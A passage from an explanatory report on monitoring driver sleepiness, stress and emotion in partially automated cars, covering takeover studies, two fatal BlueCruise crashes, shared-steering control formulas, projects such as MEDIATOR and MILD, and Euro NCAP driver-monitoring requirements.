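The most obvious difference from Coyne and colleagues' simulator study is the length of the drive. Twenty minutes may be too short for passive fatigue to develop, especially with breaks between drives. The vibrations could also have kept people alert by breaking the monotony, since drivers felt one every four seconds, or about 270 in 18 minutes. A researcher sat in the passenger seat, and every driver had slept at least six hours the night before.

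The Utah drivers also kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road, as the researchers had asked. If supervising an unfamiliar system took as much attention as driving, we would not expect their attention to shrink. The experiment is therefore a weak test of Young and Stanton's theory, which concerns people whose task has become easier.

Novelty is another plausible explanation, because none of the 71 had used partial automation before. Lohani and colleagues cite a study in which experienced users reported a lower workload with automation on, while newcomers reported no change. Strayer and colleagues describe Virginia Tech research in which people who had borrowed a car for a month stayed vigilant, but owners did more distracting things when the automation was on. But the owners chose when to switch it on, and may have waited for easy stretches of road to do distracting things.

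A meta-analysis that Halin and colleagues cite found that workload was not significantly lower in Level 2 driving than in manual driving. It suggests that workload might drop only for experienced users or after long drives.

Road type explains less, because the results did not differ significantly between the two Utah highways, one fairly straight with about 175,000 vehicles a day and the other winding with about 19,000. A quiet road might take more than 20 minutes to have an effect, though. A better test would study experienced owners for an hour or more, with and without automation, and without prompting them every few seconds.

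Drivers may limit the danger by choosing when to use the system. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), drivers were less likely to report using automation in riskier road conditions. This may not help the nurse, because an empty motorway at dawn doesn't look risky.

### The steps of a takeover

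Suppose the nurse is reading in a Level 3 car when it reaches roadworks it can't handle and sounds a tone. She has to notice the tone, look up at the road, and understand that her lane is ending and a van is beside her. Then she has to brake or steer, and steady the car's speed and position. People don't always complete these steps in order, so she might grab the wheel before she knows the van is there.

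Reaction time usually means the time from the request to the driver's first action. A driver who reacts quickly can still take over badly, because takeover quality means how well she handles the car after that, for example how hard she brakes, how steadily she keeps her lane and how close she comes to other vehicles.

*Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* (Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reaction time can reveal little. Its 38 participants supervised a simulated Level 2 car for about two minutes at a time, then heard a tone and saw a steering-wheel icon flash red. This happened ten times on each drive, and on four of those occasions the car ahead also braked sharply.

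The measured reaction time ended when the driver turned the wheel by more than two degrees, touched a pedal or pressed a switch on the steering wheel. Drivers mostly used the switch in harmless events (77% of takeovers) and the pedals in dangerous ones (84%). They took about a second to react on average, which is enough time to press a switch but often not enough to work out what the traffic is doing.

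On one of the two drives, participants also did a digit-memory task like the one Li and colleagues used, but this did not slow their reactions. In other research that Goodridge and colleagues review, mental load did not change drivers' braking and steering reactions, but drivers took longer to cross into the next lane after they started steering. The suggested reason is that seeing a car quickly grow larger in the windscreen triggers braking almost automatically, whereas changing lanes requires drivers to check the mirrors, the obstacle and the new lane.

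### Whether pupils show that a driver is ready

The memory task increased the average pupil diameter from 3.83 to 4.12 millimetres, and the statistical model predicts a similar increase in about 90% of people. A camera could therefore detect mental load, at least in a simulator with constant lighting.

Goodridge and colleagues found that pupil measurements did not reliably predict how fast drivers took over. Laboratory studies have linked greater pupil widening after a signal to a faster response, but Goodridge and colleagues did not find this link, and they found only weak signs that unsteady pupils just before the takeover request meant a slower reaction. They suggest that real driving movements vary too much for such a subtle relationship to show.

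Pupils that were already wide also widened less after the request. The increase was about 0.27 millimetres smaller for each extra millimetre of starting size, after correcting for the tendency of large pupils to shrink anyway. A small pupil response could therefore come from a driver who was already working hard, and treating it as a sign of inattention would then be a mistake.

Two minutes of supervision is too short to produce much passive fatigue, so these results say little about drowsy drivers.

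### Sleepy drivers and drivers who have just woken

A sleepy driver may miss the tone during a lapse. A louder or repeated tone could get her attention, but it wouldn't help her understand the traffic. If she has had only a short recovery sleep, Schlitter and colleagues' results suggest she might respond to the tone at once and still be slow to realise the van is in her way.

Drivers who fall asleep also face sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking. In a 2020 simulator study, Johanna Wörle and colleagues let people fall asleep during automated driving, then woke them to take over. The drivers reacted more slowly and drove worse than they did after staying awake.

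Sleep inertia can affect a driver even when she has just had the sleep she needed. A nap might leave the nurse safer for the rest of her journey but unfit to drive for the first few minutes after waking. A car that monitored only eyelid closure could miss this, because her eyes might be wide open, so it would also need to record how recently she woke. An earlier takeover request would give her more time to react, but it would improve her driving only if enough of the grogginess wore off before she took control.

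Her usual sleeping habits would be a poor substitute for that information. In *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study, 38 people wore a wristband and answered daily questions for a week before simulated takeovers. Differences between people accounted for only 15% of the variation in reported sleep quality, so most of the variation was between nights or in how a person happened to answer. For heart-rate variability during sleep, the figure was 82%. Such a stable measure is useful for telling people apart, but less promising as a guide to whether someone is fit to drive today. Hakiminejad and colleagues left the link between the week's data and driving for later analyses.

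### Emotion and stress

In 2020, Na Du and colleagues tested the effects of arousal and valence (how pleasant an emotion is) separately, using film clips to produce different emotions in 32 people before simulated takeovers. High arousal did not make them take over faster, so exciting the driver may not remedy the dangers of low arousal in automated driving. Pleasant emotions made their takeovers smoother, with lower peak acceleration and peak jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes.

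The acceleration measure combines braking with swerving. If $a_x$ is acceleration along the road and $a_y$ is acceleration across it, then

$$a=\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}.$$

Braking at 3 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² gives a combined acceleration of 5 m/s². A low peak usually means that the driver handled the situation calmly, but it could also mean that she braked too gently for the danger. The result suggests that pleasant emotions may help in ordinary takeovers, but it is less informative about emergencies.

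Acute stress seems to affect takeover quality too. In *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu put 30 people under no, low or high stress before takeovers in a Level 3 simulator. High stress worsened lane keeping on highways and city streets. On highways, the stressed drivers also drove more cautiously.

This contrasts with the steadier lane keeping that Pavlidis and colleagues found during stressful questions and Peters and colleagues found in stressed truck drivers. Those drivers had been steering throughout. After a takeover, a driver has to regain her feel for the car while correcting its path, and stress may interfere more with that than with continuous steering. No study in this evidence compared the two situations in the same stressed drivers, so differences in the tasks or the kind of stress could also explain the contrast.

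### Two crashes with BlueCruise

At Level 2, a dangerous situation may arise without any takeover request. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes two fatal crashes in 2024 where this happened. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling at night in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. It hit a stationary car, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact.

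A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze and head position. The system gave an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore look elsewhere about 96% of the time without triggering an alert.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at 120 km/h when it hit a Honda standing in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at these places in turn:

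| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The car covered about 167 metres in that time, and he looked at the road for one second. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. It had given alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each after at least five seconds of looking away. NTSB investigators calculate that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

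Short glances are especially unreliable when a hazard is unlikely. In experiments with brief clips of traffic, viewers needed only a quarter to half a second to identify hazards with 80% accuracy when half the clips contained one, but they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of clips did. A driver on a quiet highway has little reason to expect a stationary car, so he may need a longer look than the system required.

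Investigators of the San Antonio crash found no evidence of fatigue and attributed the driver's failure to respond to distraction and overreliance on the automation. A single image from two seconds before the crash shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, which could suggest drowsiness or only a blink.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, where the Ford was travelling at about 117 km/h through roadworks with a 72 km/h limit. It hit a car that had stopped behind a disabled one, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The monitoring system had given an alert 26 seconds before the crash. For the final five seconds, it recorded the Ford driver as looking at the road and classed her as attentive with high confidence.

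The camera's image shows the driver holding an object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, holding a phone. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera could estimate the direction of his gaze but could not detect what was blocking his view.

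The Philadelphia driver was also drunk. The investigators estimate that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. They attribute the crash to her impairment, distraction, overreliance and speeding.

The two crashes show that gaze direction alone is weak evidence of readiness to take over. Neither establishes that automation lowered the driver's arousal, since people can disengage because they trust the car, even when they are wide awake. KVIA reports that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the findings on the monitoring system, which was designed to reset its timer after a short glance.

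The camera system on these cars was not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford had a separate feature for drowsiness, but it used changes in steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering. If the nurse had switched on BlueCruise in one of these cars at six in the morning, she would have turned off the only feature designed to detect that she was falling asleep.

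## Ways a state estimate can change what the vehicle does

Detecting that the nurse is falling asleep helps only if the car then responds usefully. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statement*, which describes a planned simulator study of drowsiness alerts, that detection showed promise but that "the problem of how the vehicle should respond remains unanswered". The agency has since described a sequence in which the car first alerts the driver and then adjusts its technology to her needs.

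### From suggesting a break to stopping the car

The table lists seven responses, starting with those that take the least control from the driver.

| Response | State that could justify it | Cost of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a break | Sleepiness, or fatigue after a long drive | An unnecessary message, and drivers who learn to ignore it |
| Warn earlier | Sleepiness, distraction, or attention narrowed by stress | Warnings about hazards the driver has already seen |
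| Strengthen lane support | Sleepiness that delays steering corrections | A steering wheel that resists a deliberate swerve |
| Lengthen the takeover time | Sleepiness, recent waking, or absorption in another task | Less automated driving for an alert driver, or too little time for a drowsy one |
| Refuse or end automation | Sleepiness or inattention at Level 2 | Lost support for an alert driver, or nobody steering if the driver is asleep |
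| Offer automation | Overload, acute stress or distraction; sleepiness only if the car needs nobody to take over | A bored driver who becomes less ready to take over |
| Stop the car | Sleep or loss of consciousness | A stationary car in moving traffic |

Offering automation is hard to place in this order. The driver can decline, so an offer restricts her less than a refusal by the car does. But if she accepts, the car does all the steering and braking.

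Sleepiness can be a reason to refuse automation or to offer it, depending on the level of automation. At Level 2, lane centring could make a sleepy driver sleepier while she still has to watch the road, so there is a case for not letting her switch it on. A Level 4 car should offer to drive. A Level 3 car could relieve her for now, but might later need her to take over when she is asleep.

Turning automation off during a drive is riskier than refusing to turn it on. If the nurse has already nodded off with lane centring on, switching it off leaves nobody steering. It would be safer for the car to keep steering while it tries to wake her, and to block lane centring only after she has taken over.

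A longer takeover time helps only when the car can predict the problem. At 95 km/h, the current limit for Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, a car covers 264 metres in ten seconds and 528 metres in twenty. A map can show where the permitted road ends from half a kilometre away, but the sensors may not detect a broken-down lorry at that distance.

None of these responses suits anger especially well. Stronger lane support does not address tailgating, which is deliberate. Adaptive cruise control could prevent very short following distances, but a driver who objects can switch it off.

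### How sure the car has to be

Let $p$ be the probability that the driver is impaired. Acting when she is fine costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing when she is impaired costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. The expected cost of acting is then $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

$$p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

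In the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector and a rare state, only 21.5% of alarms were correct, so $p$ is 21.5% after one alarm. Suppose the car is deciding whether to give collision warnings earlier, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is well below 21.5%, so the earlier warning is justified. For a forced stop on a motorway, suppose a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/3, or about 33%, so the stop is not justified. When $p$ is 21.5%, a response is justified if a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

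The ratio is low for a forced stop because a mistaken stop can kill someone. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes, the Ford hit a stationary car. Stopping at a service area is much less dangerous than stopping in a live lane, so the same estimate might justify the first but not the second.

The rule also assumes that acting removes the whole cost of a miss, which a warning rarely does. If the response prevents a share $e$ of the harm, the threshold becomes

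$$\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+e\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

With a cost ratio of 20, a warning that prevents a quarter of the harm has a threshold of about 17% and still passes, but one that prevents a tenth has a threshold of 33% and fails. False alarms can push a warning towards failing, because drivers respond less after hearing many of them.

A mild response can also provide evidence for or against a stronger one. Suppose the car asks the nurse to press a button, and 40% of drowsy drivers fail to do so in time, compared with 2% of alert ones. If she doesn't press it, the probability that she is impaired rises from 21.5% to

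$$\frac{0.215\times0.40}{0.215\times0.40+0.785\times0.02}\approx85\%,$$

which is well above the threshold for a stop. If she does press it, the probability falls to about 14%, and the car should do no more than warn her. (The response rates are invented.) In simulator research for the U.S. Department of Transportation, alerts that escalated in stages led to fewer drowsy lane departures and steadier lane keeping than single alerts did.

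Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, describe a similar idea for takeovers, the "diagnostic takeover request", in which the car uses the driver's first reaction to predict whether the takeover will be risky. This gains some time, but it can't help if the only way to detect that the driver is unfit is to ask her to take over a few seconds before she has to.

### Sharing the steering

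Lane support need not be simply on or off. Under shared control, the driver and the car steer at the same time. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the most intuitive way of combining them, a weighted sum:

$$u_s=\lambda u_h+(1-\lambda)u_c.$$

Here $u_h$ is the driver's steering, $u_c$ is the steering the car's controller calculates, and $u_s$ is the combined steering the vehicle follows. The weight $\lambda$ is the driver's share, from 0 to 1.

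Suppose the nurse is drifting out of her lane with the wheel straight, and the controller calculates a correction of 4 degrees. If her share is 0.9, the car steers back by 0.4 degrees. If the car estimates that she is drowsy and cuts her share to 0.4, it steers back by 2.4 degrees. But if she is actually awake and turns the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a pedestrian the sensors have missed, she gets 9 degrees with a share of 0.9 and only 4 with a share of 0.4.

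How much a driver notices the automation's steering corrections depends on the hardware. In haptic shared control, a motor applies force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel the correction and push against it. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) explains that drivers can take or give up authority by changing how much their arms yield to the wheel. In a steer-by-wire car, a computer can mix the driver's input with its own between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the driver might turn the steering wheel 10 degrees and not understand why the car hardly turns.

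The same paper makes the usual argument that the weight should depend on the driver's state, with the car gaining authority as the driver's capacity shrinks. According to *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), haptic guidance reduces fatigued drivers' risk of leaving the lane, but few researchers had studied weights that follow the driver's state. *Effective Finite Time Stability Control for Human-Machine Shared Vehicle Following System* (2024) describes an earlier method that applies the idea to speed, gradually giving the car more authority when the driver shows signs of fatigue or distraction.

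Another approach sets the weight by whether the driver and the controller agree. In *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the car multiplies the two steering inputs and adds up the products over a period. If both have been steering the same way, the total is positive and the car takes a larger share of the control. If they have been steering in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver gets most of the control. This protects an alert driver who is avoiding something the car has missed. It would be the wrong choice for a driver who wakes up and turns towards the crash barrier, because a disagreement doesn't show who is right.

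Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2020), in *Shared Lateral Control with On-Line Adaptation of the Automation Degree*, combine the driver's steering effort with an estimate of her state. If $T$ is the force she puts into turning the wheel, as a share of the maximum, and $D$ is a rating from the monitoring system between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), their activity score with the settings they illustrate is

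$$\theta=1-e^{-(2T)^3D^3}.$$

The controller's steering force is then multiplied by

$$\mu=\frac{1}{1+\left|\frac{\theta-0.5}{0.38}\right|^{-4}}+0.25.$$

The driver gets full support when her activity is near 0 or 1, and a quarter of that at 0.5. This is meant to help both people who are doing too little and people who are struggling with too much, as the inverted-U curve would suggest.

| Steering effort $T$ | State rating $D$ | Activity $\theta$ | Share of full support |
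|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 26% |

In the first two rows, support nearly triples when the state rating halves, as intended. In the last row, the driver is in the same poor state but turns the wheel as hard as she can, and her support drops back to 26%. This happens because the formula multiplies effort by state, so high effort can offset a poor state rating. A drowsy driver who wakes suddenly and turns the wheel hard would therefore get about as little help as an alert driver steering normally.

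Nguyen and colleagues tested the design only in computer simulations, with a mathematical model in place of the driver. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that the driver and the car can fail to cooperate when the car misjudges the traffic or the driver's intentions.

### Keeping the support steady

If the driver's share of steering control depends on a noisy estimate of their state, the steering support can rise and fall even when that state has barely changed. Suppose the car estimates the probability of drowsiness once a second and cuts the driver's share from 0.9 to 0.4 whenever the estimate reaches 0.5. Small fluctuations around 0.5 would then switch the share back and forth between those two values.

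| Second | Raw estimate | Driver's share | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.49 |

When the wheel is straight and the controller's correction is 4 degrees, the car's steering jumps between 0.4 and 2.4 degrees every second. The driver may try to counteract each jump, which adds movement.

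Smoothing replaces each raw estimate with a running average. The last column uses

$$\bar p_t=0.8\,\bar p_{t-1}+0.2\,p_t,$$

so each new estimate contributes a fifth of the new average. The smoothed values stay below 0.5 and the driver keeps her share of 0.9. If the errors in successive estimates are independent, this much smoothing eventually cuts their typical size to a third.

Smoothing also delays the vehicle's response. Suppose the driver nods off and the raw estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.9. The smoothed estimate takes three seconds to pass 0.5, during which a car at 110 km/h covers about 92 metres. If each new estimate contributed only a twentieth of the smoothed value, the steering would be steadier still, but the delay would be 11 seconds, or about 336 metres. A long eyelid closure should therefore trigger its own response, without waiting for the smoothed estimate to rise.

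Smoothing alone may not be enough if the average settles close to 0.5, because small movements would still carry it back and forth across that threshold. Using separate thresholds for strengthening and weakening support, which engineers call hysteresis, solves this. The car might strengthen its support when the smoothed estimate rises above 0.6, weaken it only when the estimate falls below 0.4, and keep its current setting in between. This works as long as the remaining noise is smaller than the gap between the thresholds, but it also makes a mistaken increase in support last longer.

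Wang and colleagues describe a related design, first developed for wheelchairs and industrial robots. The human has full control in safe situations, and the controller takes over in dangerous ones. In a hysteresis zone between the two, the human and the controller share control by a preset rule. Other designers use a smooth curve instead of steps, and one team used such a curve to turn a drowsiness monitor's separate categories into a continuous weight.

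Support can also oscillate without any noise if it changes the signal that controls it. Suppose the nurse's lane-position variability is 30 cm without strong support and 18 cm with it, and the car switches strong support on above 25 cm and off below 20 cm. The car measures 30 cm and switches the support on. Her variability falls to 18 cm, so the support switches off, the weaving returns and the cycle repeats, although she has been equally sleepy throughout. More smoothing would only slow the cycle down. The car needs a signal that its support affects less, such as eyelid closure, or an off threshold below a sleepy driver's variability with support.

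Stability guarantees in control engineering cover only part of this problem. Nguyen and colleagues designed their controller so that, within limits on wind and starting position, the simulated car stays in its lane whatever value the support takes between 25% and 100%. But they model the driver with a fixed formula that turns what she sees into steering, and a driver who stops responding for two seconds does not follow that formula.

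### Adding up what the driver and the car can do

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck's DEV (driver, environment, vehicle) framework extends adaptation from steering support to the overall level of automation. It takes three indices as input, each from 0 to 1. Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Environment complexity is the share of those resources needed to drive safely on the current road. Vehicle engagement is the share of the automation's resources that is available, where 1 means the car can drive itself anywhere.

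The car would use these to estimate the risk, then switch assistance functions on or off to reduce it. The loop is closed because the change affects the driver, so the car has to measure her state again. For a road of fixed complexity, Halin and colleagues define the cumulative deficit as

$$CD=(1-\text{driver involvement})+(1-\text{vehicle engagement})-1.$$

If the nurse's involvement is 0.3 and the car's engagement is 0.6, the deficit is $0.7+0.4-1=0.1$. A positive deficit means the two together can't do the whole task. Under the framework, the car would act before the deficit becomes positive, for example by making a safety stop. If a coffee raised her involvement to 0.6, the deficit would be −0.2, leaving some capacity to spare.

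The sum is reliable only if the driver and the car cooperate perfectly, but they may be good at the same things. A drowsy driver and a Level 2 car might both keep to the lane on a straight road and both miss a stationary vehicle. The car would then crash even though the numbers add up to more than enough.

Driver involvement is also difficult to calculate. One option Halin and colleagues suggest is a weighted average of drowsiness, workload, distraction, emotion and intoxication. With equal weights, a driver who is fast asleep but otherwise unimpaired would have a deficit of only 0.2. Taking the worst of the five values would avoid this. They also suggest judging directly whether the driver is taking in enough information for the situation, whether or not she is drowsy.

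DEV also reverses the usual order of responses by adjusting the automation first and acting on the driver only when that can't make up for her low involvement. Halin and colleagues argue that drivers should be free to rest as long as this doesn't add much risk. That is reasonable in a car that can safely drive itself for a while, but a Level 2 car that can't handle the road without the driver may also be unable to stop safely without her.

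Nobody has built DEV. Its designers do not specify how to measure the indexes, how to turn them into a risk or which functions to switch on. In her doctoral dissertation, Halin describes finding the best way to allocate driving tasks between human and car as a key research challenge.

### ADAS&ME and MEDIATOR

Two EU projects came closer to working systems. One of them, ADAS&ME, began in 2016 and covered cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles. Its design used estimates of sleepiness, fatigue, stress, inattention and emotion, along with information about the traffic, to decide when to adapt warnings and when to transfer control between the human and the automation. The partners also built demonstration vehicles.

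The MEDIATOR project ran from 2019 to 2023 and aimed to give control to the driver or the automation, whichever was fitter to drive. According to CORDIS's *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads*, one module monitors the driver for fatigue, distraction and discomfort, and another monitors the automation. A decision module compares the two, and an interface communicates with the driver. Depending on the urgency, the decision module can recommend a change of automation level, trigger a corrective action or enforce an emergency action.

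The comparison uses forecasts. Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* describes two for the driver: the time until she is no longer fit to drive, and the time until she is fit again. For the automation, MEDIATOR estimates a fitness score and predicts when the score will fall below a cut-off.

Suppose the nurse will be unfit to drive in 12 minutes, and the car will reach roadworks it can't handle in 25. The automation could take over now, but if she is still unfit at the roadworks, neither of them can drive. If she needs 20 minutes to recover, she can rest while the car drives. If she needs 40, the car should get her to a rest area before the roadworks. A system that compared only the current fitness of the driver and the automation would miss the problem until the car had nearly reached the roadworks.

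Making these forecasts is harder than estimating her present state. The forecast of her recovery would also have to allow for sleep inertia. MEDIATOR also takes drivers' preferences into account, but not at the expense of safety.

The project put its system, or parts of it, into six prototypes: two driving simulators, a virtual-reality set-up, a computer simulation and two vehicles. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes the road tests. For the first study, in Italy, engineers fitted a right-hand-drive Jeep with a dummy steering wheel and pedals on the left. The participant sat there while a professional on the right did all the driving. Sixteen people tried out signals in this car, including lights, speech, vibration and an inflating cushion.

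A study in Sweden used the same arrangement with 50 people and four driving modes, from manual driving to one in which the participant could sleep. When the system detected distraction, it recommended switching to a higher level of automation if one was available. It had two levels of warning for fatigue. These tests could show how people reacted to the offers and warnings, but not whether a real automated car could have done the driving it offered. For a third study, the project used a prototype vehicle that combined all the modules.

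### A language model that only gives advice

*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Level 2 cars that is not allowed to steer, brake or accelerate. The system, whose full name is Mediator-in-the-Loop-Driving, uses two AI models. The first uses video from inside and outside the car to summarise what the driver and the traffic are doing. The second combines this summary with a profile of the driver, the car's limits and the relevant traffic rules, and writes a plan. The plan can include driving suggestions (such as a longer following distance), messages to the driver, and changes to the air conditioning or cabin lighting.

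MILD summarises ten seconds of video at a time and starts a new summary every two seconds. In most cases, it then writes the plan within about a second and a half. This is fast enough to suggest a break, but far too slow to respond to the lorry that swings out in front of the nurse. Wang and colleagues leave emergencies to the car's other systems.

During training, software scores each plan from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on whether the plan respects the law, the car's limits, the driver's preferences and the situation, in that order of importance. The rest depends on whether it cites evidence (30%) and is complete (20%). If $L$ is the severity of the worst violation, from 0 for none to 4 for breaking the law, and $V$ is the number of violations, then the part for respecting the rules is

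$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{L}{4}-0.1\min(V,10)\right).$$

The formula only deducts points for breaking the law, although Wang and colleagues call the law a hard boundary. A plan that breaks one traffic law gets zero for this part of the score, but can still score 0.5 overall if it is complete and cites all its evidence. A lawful plan that ignores two of the driver's preferences gets 0.3 for this part. If it is complete but cites only a third of its evidence, it scores $0.15+0.10+0.20=0.45$ overall, less than the illegal plan. Wang and colleagues suggest also running the checks in the car, where they could block a plan before the driver sees it. These checks would be necessary in any case, because the trained models still wrote a forbidden steering, brake or throttle command in 0.35% to 1.03% of plans on the main dataset.

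MILD is working software, but nobody has driven with it. Wang and colleagues tested it on recorded data and asked 20 drivers to judge whether its plans sounded appropriate. When a driver's emotion or behaviour was the main problem, the raters gave the plans 4.5 out of 5 for adequacy, compared with 2.9 for plans made without information from inside the car.

### Calming or waking an emotional driver

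Adjusting the cabin is a gentler way to respond to a driver's emotion than taking control of the car. In one of MILD's test cases, an anxious driver who dislikes noise is parking in heavy traffic. The plan is to tell her to watch the gaps around the car, set the temperature to 23°C, bring in fresh air and reduce spoken and repeated alerts. In another, an angry and distracted driver is reversing in the rain. The plan is to suggest a brief pause, direct fresh air at his face and switch the lighting to cool white.

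Suggesting a pause makes sense whether or not the driver is angry, since he is distracted and reversing in the rain. The case for cool white light is much weaker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice draws on the language model's general knowledge and that later studies would need to test whether such changes help. The model that classifies drivers' emotions from video was also wrong in about a quarter of cases, even by the dataset's own labels.

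Changing the lighting by mistake does little harm, so even a doubtful estimate could justify it. Reducing alerts may calm an anxious driver, but it could also remove a warning about a cyclist behind her whom she hasn't seen. A car could drop repeated and low-priority sounds and keep its collision warnings.

Calming the driver can also be the wrong aim. In the minutes after the lorry swings out, the nurse is angry and still very sleepy, and the anger may be helping to keep her awake. Soft music and warm air might calm her but make it harder for her to stay awake. If she is already too aroused to drive at her best, an alerting response such as a vibrating seat could make her driving worse. If her eyelids were drooping before she braked, the car would do better to keep the cabin cool and direct her to the next rest area than to try to calm her.

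## What safety ratings and laws already require

The EU requires every new car to warn a sleepy driver, and cars earn safety rating points if they also brake earlier when the driver is sleepy. The US Congress ordered a rule requiring cars to prevent or limit driving by impaired people, but the regulator has not written it.

### Euro NCAP's four stages of sleepiness

Euro NCAP tests new cars and publishes star ratings for buyers, but the ratings have no legal force. Its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026) offers up to 25 points for driver monitoring, with 15 for distraction, including phone use, and 10 for impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness. Euro NCAP calls these last three "non-transient" because a driver can't recover from them without time away from the wheel.

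| State | When the car must recognise it | Response that earns the points |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the Karolinska scale (KSS) at the latest, or an equivalent | A warning or a suggested rest area, plus earlier forward support and firmer lane support |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | A more urgent warning, plus the same support or assisted driving |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | As for microsleep |
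| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | An emergency function that slows the car to a stop or below 10 km/h |

Euro NCAP gives two of the ten points for detecting impairment from other causes, such as alcohol or drugs. For drowsiness, a car earns half a point for warning the driver and one and a half points for changing its braking and steering support.

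KSS ratings are whole numbers, so "above 7" means 8 or higher, which is late for some drivers. The younger drivers in Cai and colleagues' track study averaged only 7.1, yet the instructor had to stop more than half of them. The car is also allowed up to ten minutes at 50 km/h or more to learn how a driver behaves before it has to detect drowsiness, and it has to start learning again on every journey.

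Suppose the nurse falls asleep at 110 km/h. The car warns her within two seconds of her eyes closing, classes her as asleep after three seconds and as unresponsive after six. The emergency function must activate within five seconds of its own distinct warning starting. If that warning starts at six seconds, the car might not begin to stop until eleven seconds after her eyes closed, when it has travelled about 336 metres. Until then she depends on the collision and lane systems.

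### What 200 milliseconds can do

Forward support means the forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Euro NCAP requires at least one of them to act at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. This applies when the car is approaching a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle or a slower car. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car gains

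$$13.9\times0.2\approx2.8\text{ metres}.$$

If the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and start working 2.8 metres sooner, the impact speed changes from $v$ to

$$\sqrt{v^2-2\times8\times2.8}.$$

A collision that would have happened at 40 km/h then happens at about 32 km/h, and one that would have happened at 24 km/h or less doesn't happen. These figures assume that the car brakes by itself. If only the warning comes earlier, the benefit depends on how the driver responds.

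A night without sleep slowed the median reaction in the vigilance test described earlier by 58 milliseconds, so 200 milliseconds more than covers that typical slowing. It does little for a lapse that lasts for seconds. (Whether such adaptation prevents crashes on real roads is a separate question.)

Lane support must reliably keep distracted or impaired drivers from drifting out of the lane. For attentive drivers it must do less, and it may omit both the warning and the steering correction. This makes the system more tolerable for someone who deliberately drives close to a line, but it also makes misjudging the driver's state more dangerous. Just before the Philadelphia crash, Ford's monitoring system classed a drunk driver as attentive with high confidence. Under this scheme, a car that made the same mistake would give a drunk driver its weakest lane support.

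The protocol does not score emotional states or stress, so a car that recognised a driver's anger and lengthened its following distance would earn no credit for it. Laughing and singing appear only in a list of behaviours, along with sneezing and eating, and the manufacturer must describe how these affect the monitoring.

### When the sensitive mode ends

After a distraction, the car can return to normal sensitivity two seconds after the driver becomes attentive again, or one second after she looks back at the road if the glance was short. After drowsiness, it must stay more sensitive than normal until the journey ends or it detects that she is no longer impaired. Euro NCAP allows this earlier return to normal so that a car can correct a false detection, but the manufacturer must show convincingly how the car detects that the impairment has ended.

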